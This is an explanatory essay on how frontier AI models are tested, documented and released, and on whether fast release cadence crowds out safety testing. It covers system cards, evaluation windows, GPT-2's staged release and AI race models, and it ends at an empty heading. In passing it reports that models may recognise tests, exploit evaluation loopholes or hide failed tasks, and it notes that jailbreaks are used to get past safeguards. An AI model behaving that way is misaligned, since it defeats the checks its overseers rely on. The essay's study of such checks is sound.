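# The pace of frontier AI releases and its relation to safety practice

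## How a frontier model is tested, documented and released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other companies build such models and regularly replace them with stronger ones. Before a release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, adds protections, and decides whether to let the public use it. It reports the tests, risks and protections in a system card, which some companies call a model card. A card can appear well after the model it describes, and people disagree about why. Progress may be too fast for the documentation to keep up, or companies may be releasing models faster than they can test them.

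### From training to internal use

Training adjusts a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its output. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data. In post-training, the developer turns it into a usable assistant or agent using worked examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces behavior that scores well. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and a test result applies directly only to the checkpoint tested. Two more weeks of post-training can add an ability or make the model refuse less reliably, so the earlier result is only indirect evidence about the model released to the public.

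Developers therefore spread their tests over the training period. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, quotes several such schedules in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Microsoft's policy provides for a quick screening during pre-training, after pre-training, and before deployment. Under Meta's policy, the company tests a first checkpoint and tests more deeply only if that checkpoint performs well enough to cause concern.

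Training can be hazardous once a model works with real tools. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is based on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear engineers already write. This documentation is for the people deciding whether to continue training, while the public system card comes later and has other readers.

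A model's first regular users are usually the company's own staff, in a stage called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places this stage between research and external deployment. During research, the model stays in a sandbox, an environment closed off from outside systems. During internal deployment, the company tests the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers and users intend) and monitors it closely. In external deployment, the protections must also hold against misuse at scale. Staff give the model real work, which brings out behaviour that a prepared test can miss. But OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that the habits of its own researchers may not carry over to other settings.

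A model used inside the company with wide permissions can also damage outside systems before its public release. California's Senate Bill 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, separately requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

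### Testing inside and outside the company

The simplest evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Capability evaluations measure what a model could help someone do, such as find exploitable flaws in software or produce a pathogen. Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it meets an obstacle, such as whether it bypasses an explicit denial or hides from the user that it failed to finish a task.

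A low score on a capability evaluation can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. Testers often use a variant that does not refuse harmful requests, because refusals hide abilities that an attacker may later find a way to reach. Elicitation has no natural end point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

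To ration its testing effort under the same framework, OpenAI starts by running each covered model through automated evaluations before deployment, with performance levels fixed in advance. A score below the level can help rule out that the model has reached a new threshold of danger. A score above it is a warning but not proof, so the company weighs it alongside slower evidence from expert consultation, expensive third-party tests and red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make the model cause harm. More computers speed up the automated evaluations, but they help much less with a trial that compares novices working with and without the model, because someone still has to recruit the novices and wait for them to finish.

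Behavioural evaluations have a different weakness, which is that the model may detect that it is being tested. OpenAI notes in its account of alignment measurement that this can lead testers to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use, and that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look plainly artificial to the next. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with auditor agents, AI systems given considerable computing power to repeatedly vary a task and look for failures too rare to appear in ordinary traffic.

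Outside testers, typically government institutes and independent research organisations, then evaluate the model. The time they have with it before its release is the evaluation window. The length of this window can be misleading because access differs so much. Some testers get little more than a chat interface. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has offered four outside assessors, according to their needs, access to checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the staff responsible. A week with that kind of access is more useful than a week with a chat interface. Testers who start early get more time, but the checkpoint they test may differ from the one released. If they wait for the final checkpoint, they have only the time left before release.

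### Safeguards, decision and system card

Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a model could do with the abilities it has. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who has access, and monitoring use. Safeguards need their own tests, and the usual attack is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the refusals. Amazon's policy, as METR quotes it, provides for a new evaluation after the safeguards are in place, to see whether they reduce the risk. A team cannot choose the right safeguards until it knows roughly what the model can do, so an alarming capability result in the last week before launch leaves the safeguards team with a lot of work and little time to do it.

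The developer then decides whether to release the model, using its safety framework, a published policy on which abilities it tests for and what protections each level requires. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on capabilities and one on safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership makes the decision and may accept some remaining risk. The same company therefore sets the thresholds, weighs the evidence and profits from the launch, which is one reason outsiders care about the documents.

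OpenAI writes in the governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A developer that works this way can release a model before settling whether it has crossed the threshold, provided that the stronger protections are in place. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes the choice of benchmarks, thresholds and rollout policy used to vet a candidate model as a configuration that is part of the software supply chain. Outsiders need that configuration as well as the scores to judge a release.

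The public learns about this work through the system card, which normally summarises the company's internal reports. The company may or may not have finished those reports long before the card appears. Senate Bill 53 now requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Companies that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must also give the EU's AI Office a separate Model Report. They must update it if the case for accepting the risks has been seriously weakened, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

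### After the launch

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* distinguishes internal, limited and controlled deployment, closed release and open release. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group and widens access as it finds and fixes problems. In an open release, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that affect when to test.

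Testing continues after launch. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before deployment catches some kinds of failure but cannot fully predict how a system will behave in complex social and technical settings, where it interacts with outside data and other automated systems. Developers monitor live traffic with classifiers, automated detection and human review. Under their incident procedures, once someone notices a problem, a team establishes its cause and extent, contains it, and determines whether the law requires a report.

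When the developer updates the model, a smaller version of the cycle begins. Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted by METR, calls for a further risk assessment of a later version only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The documents for updates are also shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is a typical example. It refers to the parent model's card for most safeguards, gives new safety scores, and bases part of its capability judgement on near-final checkpoints. It also includes early measurements, with wide error bars, from A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. OpenAI continues these measurements after launch, so the card covers only what was known when it was published.

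### Four quantities and an invented timeline

Arguments about "speed" often confuse four things. Capability pace is how fast the abilities of the best models grow, whether or not anyone releases those models. Release cadence is how often a developer makes a new or updated model available to others. The evaluation window, as above, is the time testers have before release. Documentation lag is the time between a model becoming available and the publication of an adequate account of its abilities and risks. A two-page card published on launch day is not adequate, and does not end the lag, if it leaves out the serious risks.

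In a hypothetical release, a developer saves the final checkpoint on day 60, and outside testers have access to the model from day 70 to day 77. The developer releases the model to the public on day 84 and publishes an adequate system card on day 105.

- Evaluation window: 77 − 70 = 7 days
- Documentation lag: 105 − 84 = 21 days

Suppose also that this developer launches a new model every 84 days. Each quantity can then move while the other three stay where they are:

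| Change to the invented timeline | Capability pace | Release cadence | Evaluation window | Documentation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | every 84 days | 7 days | 21 days |
| Research doubles the gain from one model to the next | doubled | every 84 days | 7 days | 21 days |
| The same progress comes out in twice as many, smaller steps | baseline | every 42 days | 7 days | 21 days |
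| Outside testers start on day 63 | baseline | every 84 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| The card appears on launch day | baseline | every 84 days | 7 days | 0 days |

In the second row, the dates are unchanged, but the testers have the same seven days to examine a much larger jump in ability. The schedule in the third row is feasible on paper, since only 24 days separate the final checkpoint from the launch and a 42-day cycle has room for them. The dates alone do not show whether a company could keep to it, because the same people may run the tests, repair the safeguards and write the card.

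A large developer that followed the invented timeline would violate Senate Bill 53 if it published its risk summaries only in the late card.

### What would count as healthy development

If "healthy" is to mean more than "fast" or "slow", it has to describe something that an observer could check.

One condition is that the developer knows the serious risks before it exposes people to them. A year after launch, an observer can list the risks that have come to light and check which ones the developer had recorded before exposure began. Exposure begins with internal deployment if the model can already reach outside systems at that point. Every developer will miss some risks, but a miss is more damning when an existing test would have caught the problem and nobody ran it.

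Developers should also find and correct errors quickly. Their speed can be measured over two intervals, from launch to discovery and from discovery to a working repair. The number of reported errors is a poor substitute, because a company that monitors carefully will report more of them. When weights are openly released, the second interval may never end, because old copies stay in use.

The hardest condition to measure is that safeguards improve at least as fast as abilities, because the two have no common unit. A workable approximation is to give skilled attackers the same budget against each new model and record how long they take to get past its safeguards. If a model could do more harm than its predecessor and attackers get past its safeguards just as quickly, the safeguards have fallen behind.

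A lag of 21 days is compatible with passing or failing all of these tests. In one version of the invented timeline, the developer finishes every evaluation by day 80 and spends the following weeks editing and checking the text. In another, it is still running its biology tests on day 100. The card appears on day 105 in both versions, but only in the second does the public have the model for more than two weeks before anyone has finished measuring its risks.

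On the favourable reading, the card lags behind the release because abilities grow faster than anyone can document them. This reading assumes that the developer already knows the serious risks and learns the rest through iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive models to learn from their use. On the critical reading, the card is late because the testing is late, and the developer chose a launch date too early for its safety work to be finished.

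## The case that documents can lag because progress is real

Late documentation can be a sign of real progress. A document describes a model as it was when tested, and other staff keep improving models while the testers write up their results. By publication day, the company's best model is therefore somewhat better than the one in the document, even if the testers were thorough and quick.

### Growth multiplied by delay

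If abilities improve at a steady rate, the size of the gap is a simple product:

gap in capability = growth rate × delay

Suppose that the best models gain 15 points a year on an index of general capability, which is close to recent measured growth, and that a company needs six weeks to publish an adequate account of a new model. In those six weeks, the best models gain about 1.7 points (15 × 6/52). If research speeds up and the models gain 30 points a year, they gain about 3.5 points in the same six weeks, so the account lags further behind even though the company is no less careful.

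| Growth per year | Delay | Gap in points (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 6 weeks | 1.7 |
| 30 points | 6 weeks | 3.5 |
| 15 points | 12 weeks | 3.5 |
| 30 points | 3 weeks | 1.7 |

New models launch at intervals, so the formula gives the average gap over time. A company that gains 15 points a year and launches a model every twelve weeks improves by about 3.5 points per launch. For six weeks after each launch, its newest model is 3.5 points ahead of the newest model that has an adequate account. The gap is zero for the next six weeks, so the average is again 1.7 points.

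A gap of 3.5 points can arise because research moves twice as fast or because a company takes twice as long to publish its documents, and an outsider who sees only the gap cannot tell which. The size of the gap is therefore poor evidence of neglect. The delay in days is more informative because it doesn't depend on the pace of research. If a company took six weeks to publish its documents two years ago and still takes six weeks, faster research explains a wider gap. If it now takes twelve weeks, its own process has changed, and outsiders can reasonably ask why.

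The delay may still have an innocent explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testers may need more time to get trustworthy results from such a model, in which case progress lengthens the delay and also widens the gap that opens up each day. This is a weaker defence than it seems, because a company that expects its next model to take longer to test can plan a later launch.

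### Three kinds of lag

People use the word "lag" for three different situations, and the growth argument covers them unequally.

In one kind of lag, the public can use a model before the developer has published an adequate account of it, as happened with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. Rapid progress explains very little of this lag, because the released model's weights do not improve while staff write about it. The developer also chose the launch date. If it waits until the document is ready, there is no delay, and therefore no gap, however fast models are improving. A defender of early release can reply that waiting leaves users without a better tool and may let rivals get ahead, which is the pressure that formal models of AI races describe. Those may be good reasons to launch early, but the developer has to defend that decision on its merits instead of pointing to the speed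 of the field.

In another case, the card appears on launch day, but the testers worked on an earlier checkpoint. This is partly because training continued during testing. At 15 points a year, two more weeks add about 0.6 points on average, but that average may understate the change. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the biggest gains of the preceding year came from post-training, the stage that typically separates a late checkpoint from the released model. A developer can freeze the model before the final tests or repeat the most important ones on the release version. If it does neither, it can at least name the checkpoint tested and describe what changed afterwards. Continued training is a reasonable excuse when the change was small and the card discloses it.

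The remaining case is a report that was adequate at launch but has since become outdated. Users find better prompts, other companies build better tools around the model, or a successor makes the old measurements irrelevant. No developer can describe in advance what people will discover in six months, so progress excuses this kind of lag almost entirely. Developers still have a duty to update the report, and the European Code of Practice sets a timetable for doing so.

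### A report with no product to launch

This argument is hard to test on companies, because a company that publishes late may be both overtaken by progress and in a hurry to sell. The second explanation doesn't apply to the International AI Safety Report, whose writers have no model to launch. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the report to give policymakers a shared account of the science, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it.

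The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* fell behind AI progress in the less than two months between the end of writing, on 5 December 2024, and publication in January 2025. In that time, OpenAI announced early test results for o3, a model that did much better than any earlier one on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio (2025) added a chair's note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

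By October 2025 the problem was bad enough for the panel to change its schedule. Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first Key Update that the field was moving too quickly for one yearly publication, with significant changes sometimes coming within weeks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, gave figures for the year's changes. The best systems' scores had risen from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult questions from over 100 fields, and from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days. The length of software task that the best system could complete half the time had risen from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. A policymaker who relied on the January edition that autumn would have had badly outdated information, even though the experts had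 done nothing wrong.

To keep up with the field, the panel published shorter updates as well as its full report. The first update, on 15 October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, on 25 November, covered risk management, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The full report still takes time to produce. The edition published on 3 February 2026 drew on evidence published before December 2025, so even its newest evidence was about two months old.

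This is good evidence that a document can go out of date without carelessness or commercial pressure. It is a much weaker defense for a developer whose report is missing. The panel was describing other people's models, and it learned about o3 from what OpenAI chose to announce. Bengio noted at the time that there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world. A developer, by contrast, sees its own model's results before anyone else and decides when others may use it.

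The panel also treats its lag as potentially harmful. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They add that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. If they are right, growth and delay are linked, and fast progress can make testing worse at the companies that cite it as an excuse. A United Nations scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs reached a similar view in its preliminary report, which said capabilities are advancing faster than scientific understanding and public oversight, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

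### Learning by releasing

OpenAI claims that releasing models is itself part of safety work, not just something safety work has to keep up with. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), the company explains that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers could only rehearse for the leap, and it would make sense to treat weak systems with more caution than they needed. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and concludes that developers should make each new system safe by studying how the existing one behaves in use.

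The argument for iterative deployment is that real use reveals threats and misuse that a laboratory would not have thought to test for, and developers can apply what they learn to the next model's safeguards. Releasing somewhat better AI at each step also gives people the benefits sooner and a chance to adjust their habits and institutions before much stronger systems arrive. On this view, some of what belongs in a good system card can only be learned from use after launch.

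Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had made a more specific proposal in April 2023, which the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. Brockman argued that early and frequent contact with reality is a way to catch prediction errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. He pointed out that the industry had so far made infrequent major upgrades, but that a company could easily offer a series of slightly better AIs, for example by deploying successive checkpoints of the same training run. If something goes wrong after a small step, fewer changes could have caused it.

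The earlier arithmetic gives this some support. At 15 points a year, a company that launches every twelve weeks makes jumps of about 3.5 points, and one that launches every six weeks makes jumps of about 1.7. If each card takes six weeks, the faster company publishes each card the day its next model comes out. Its newest model never has an adequate card, but that model is only about 1.7 points ahead of the last one documented. The slower company's gaps are twice as large, but its documents are complete for six weeks before each new launch. People who worry about large surprises will prefer the faster schedule, while those who want regulators or hospitals to be able to read about a model before relying on it will prefer the slower one.

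The benefit to society is easier to overstate. Smaller steps spread the change more evenly, but people still have to adjust to 15 points a year. They get more time only if the first steps come earlier than they otherwise would have or the developer delays the later ones.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* says that OpenAI's new view suits its commercial strategy. The argument may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to look for a case where a developer released a model gradually and recorded what it learned.

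### What happened with GPT-2

The staged release of GPT-2 is the best-documented case and also the most disputed. OpenAI announced the model, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, so it released four versions over nine months, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), came out in February. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the staged release was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

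OpenAI did learn things that affected its decision. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from versions of GPT-2. The average ratings were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but judged it too unreliable to use on its own.

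Much of this evidence, however, came from tests under controlled access. The people in the Cornell survey rated text from the 1.5-billion-parameter version before the public could download it. Public use of the smaller versions, by contrast, produced useful applications, such as code completion and grammar correction, and gave OpenAI a chance to look for abuse. Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums with a history of disinformation and found people discussing misuse, but no clear sign that anyone was carrying it out. They acknowledged that they could not see what states or other skilled groups were doing. GPT-2 is therefore at least as good an example of testing before release as of learning from release.

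Holding back a model gains time only until others can build the same thing, so the nine months were also less useful than their length suggests. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other organisations released larger language models before November.

In its 2025 post, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" from when it expected AI progress to come in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report and later the company's head of policy research, objected publicly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also denied that a belief in sudden progress played any part in the decision.

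The documents from 2019 mostly support him. They cite ordinary concerns about misuse and describe using findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones, which is close to what OpenAI recommends today. OpenAI's better argument is that the feared misuse did not turn up. But a precaution has to be judged on what people knew when they took it, and in February 2019 nobody had yet looked for it. The outcome is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's monitoring covered only the less skilled actors, and by the time the full model came out, researchers had spent months studying how to detect its text.

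Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the post treated concerns as alarmist, so that a company would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it held a model back, and would otherwise "just keep shipping". This burden matters more when evidence is slow to arrive, because whichever side has to produce conclusive evidence by launch day will usually lose.

OpenAI's conduct partly addresses Brundage's complaint. The same post says that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 the company released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra protections because it could not rule out that they would help someone make a biological weapon. But it still released both models, and Brundage's complaint was about what it takes to stop a release.

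### Whether small releases teach enough

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could keep to this, since some new systems may differ greatly from earlier ones. OpenAI partly concedes the point in its post, writing that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later models.

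The concession matters because progress on an index can look steady while a particular ability jumps. The o3 results on one test surprised Bengio and many of his colleagues, and they came from a fairly new technique of letting a model use more computing power on each problem. Experience with models that answered immediately was a weak guide to one that did not. Small steps also involve a trade-off, because the more closely a new model resembles the last one, the more reliably old lessons apply to it, but the fewer new abilities it has to learn about.

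A defender of small steps can answer that many failures are so rare that only heavy use by many kinds of people will reveal them. This is true of failures that show up quickly and that someone reports, but other effects take longer to appear than the interval between models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) finds no standard time frame for staged releases and reports that substantial research on social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. A company that launches every six weeks will have released several more models before it hears about the slow effects of the first, and it will have trouble working out which model caused them.

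What a developer learns also depends on who gets early access. Developers usually choose these users themselves, which gives them some control over what they find out. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* accepts that a staged release may not reveal every use, and proposes that a neutral third party choose the early users instead. This would bring in a wider range of people, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

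### Harms that cannot be undone

Learning from mistakes works only if the mistakes can be corrected. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that a gradual rollout may expose the world to harmful abilities before the developer has fully mitigated them. He called OpenAI's approach reckless experimentation on the public.

This objection is too strong for most failures. When a hosted chatbot gives bad legal advice or helps users insult people too readily, the company can change the model the same week, and the next version will be better as a result. The objection is much more serious for a pathogen or a major cyberattack, where the first real case may be the harm everyone was trying to prevent. It also applies to any release of model weights, because developers cannot recall them.

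The usual reply is that a company can keep a model on its own servers and withdraw it if necessary, but it can lose that option quickly. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, starting with hosted access and publishing the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began, which left the company little time to act on anything it learned from that stage.

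OpenAI's post says that if a model's risks were unacceptable even relative to its benefits, the company might test it in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed. Some launches already include a restricted stage. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 after a preview for trusted partners. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had asked for the restriction so that it could assess the model's capabilities.

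A preview of this kind keeps some of the benefit of real use while exposing fewer people. It also limits how far a developer can use iterative deployment to excuse a missing report. A developer can fairly plan to learn from public use how its model handles tax questions and add the results to the card later. That excuse doesn't extend to whether the model helps a novice produce a pathogen, because by the time public use revealed the answer, it would be too late to act on it.

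## The case that fast releases crowd out safety testing

Developers have to rule out some dangers before launch, and critics of fast releases argue that competition leaves too little time to do it. A company that tests longer than its rivals may lose customers and staff to them, so each company has a reason to test less than it would without competition. Frequent releases make this worse because the same testers have to cover more models.

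### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of the competitive part of this argument. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

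Suppose team A has capability 0.8 and chooses safety 0.6, while team B has capability 0.5 and chooses safety 0.2. A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.3, so B wins despite being less capable, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

How much safety the teams choose depends on how they value each outcome. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

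Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and can expect a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins about 60% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9). The other team has the same temptation, and both keep cutting until a further cut would cost more in risk than it gains in speed. For n teams, Armstrong and colleagues calculate that this happens at

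s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here it gives 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now 50% and each team's expected payoff is only 0.25. Both have given up safety and neither has gained any ground.

The result depends heavily on µ, which measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. At µ = 2, the same two teams would choose complete safety because skimping would gain them too little. Similarly, a real company gains little by skipping thorough testing if it adds only two weeks to a year's work, but if rivals launch every few weeks, those two weeks may decide who is ahead.

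The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does, and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

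"Racing to the Precipice", which models a race between AI teams, reports the surprising result that the danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities. In the model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If teams A and B know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), A will choose a safety level of only 0.3. This gives A a score of 0.5, which B could match only by abandoning all precautions. A larger lead would let A be more careful. When teams know nothing about each other's capabilities, none of them can tell that a rival is close behind.

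Public benchmark scores give AI companies this kind of information about their rivals. But that is a weak argument for keeping risks secret, because the teams in the model already know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, while real companies have to test to find out. The model also has only one race with one finish line, and its percentages are not estimates of real danger.

### When careful testing pays

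In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, allowed for a race that never ends, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but accepted that this may be wrong, since a later entrant can use the leader's research and knows more about the market. If being first is worth little, companies have much less reason to skimp on safety.

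Their analysis compares what a company can expect from careful development and from skimping, given a probability p that its rival will be careful. Careful development is rational if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is the company's payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone skimps, and d if both skimp.

With invented payoffs of a = 6, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 2, both companies would rather be careful together than skimp together. But each does better by skimping whatever the other does, so an agreement between them would not last. Outside pressure can change this:

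- Customers leave a company that skimps if they have a careful rival to go to. This lowers c to 5, and careful testing now pays if the company is more than two-thirds sure of its rival.
- Customers also reward the careful company when its rival skimps, which raises b to 1. The company now needs to be only more than half sure.
- Courts make any company that skimps pay 3, whatever its rival does. Starting from the original payoffs, c falls to 5 and d to −1, and careful testing pays even if the rival is certain to skimp.

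Askell and colleagues think this kind of pressure best explains why drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from being early. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that skimps on safety now can expect its rivals to do the same later. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because saving a little time may be enough to take the lead.

They also admitted that real companies can skimp on safety without meaning to, and that rivals may be unable to tell whether anyone is keeping an agreement. Both are serious problems for testing. Competitors can see one another's launch dates but not how many hours went into a biology evaluation.

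In a more recent model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the outcome depends on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, some combinations lead both players to pause and others lead both to race. In intermediate cases, either each player would prefer to pause but fears the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The laggard stops racing if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, so convincing evidence of danger could slow a race, just as an agreement could.

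### Sixty tester-weeks

Releasing more often can also reduce how much a company tests each model, even if no one decides to cut testing. Suppose its safety team can do 60 person-weeks of testing a quarter. Split evenly, that gives each model 20 person-weeks if the company releases three models a quarter, and 6 if it releases ten.

Some of that time goes to work that every release needs, such as setting up the tools and writing the system card. If this work takes four tester-weeks per release, three releases a quarter leave 48 tester-weeks for testing, and ten leave only 20. The company then does less than half as much testing in total with the same number of testers.

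The time between releases is a separate constraint. At ten releases a quarter, a new model comes out about every nine days. A four-week trial with human participants fits between two releases on the slower schedule, but on the faster one three newer models come out before it ends. A team with six tester-weeks and nine days will therefore tend to keep its automated tests and drop the slow ones, including those that provide some of the best evidence on whether a model helps novices do serious harm.

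The company could expand its testing team, but it would need 200 tester-weeks a quarter to keep 20 per release at the faster pace. It might be able to afford them if frequent releases bring in more money, and it can automate part of the work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of such automation. Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It reported completing the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

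Anthropic judged its own success here, and searching for jailbreaks is easier to automate than running a trial with novices. Still, testing capacity can grow, so fast releases crowd out testing only if the number of releases, or the difficulty of testing each one, grows faster than that capacity.

### Small updates that add up

Defenders of frequent releases reply that ten small updates do not need ten full evaluations. If three of the ten releases are major, the company can spend 16 tester-weeks on each of those and divide the remaining 12 among the seven minor ones. This is sensible if each minor update changes little, and it is roughly how Google DeepMind's policy treats later versions of a model.

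Whether a model has changed "little" depends on which earlier model it is compared with. At the 15 index points a year used earlier, a company that makes ten releases a quarter, with equally large improvements, gains about 0.4 points per release. If its rule requires a full evaluation only when a model is at least one point better than its predecessor, no release requires one. After a year, the company has released 40 models in compliance with the rule, and the latest is 15 points better than the last one it fully tested.

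If the company compares each model with the last one it fully tested, the gap passes one point at every third release. The company then runs about three full evaluations a quarter, as many as a company with three large releases, and can also learn from the small versions in between. So the reply holds if developers measure change from the last fully tested model.

An overall capability index can hide jumps in single abilities. An update can also weaken a safeguard without making the model more capable, and a rule based on capability alone would miss this. Minor releases therefore need at least a short check of refusals and filters, which takes testers' time.

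Reviews at fixed intervals offer some protection against the accumulation of small steps. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's plan to publish reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, in addition to its earlier kinds of risk report. A reviewer who assesses overall risk has less reason to be reassured by the small size of the latest step. But at the current pace, six months is long enough for a gain of about 7.5 points.

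### What happened to written commitments

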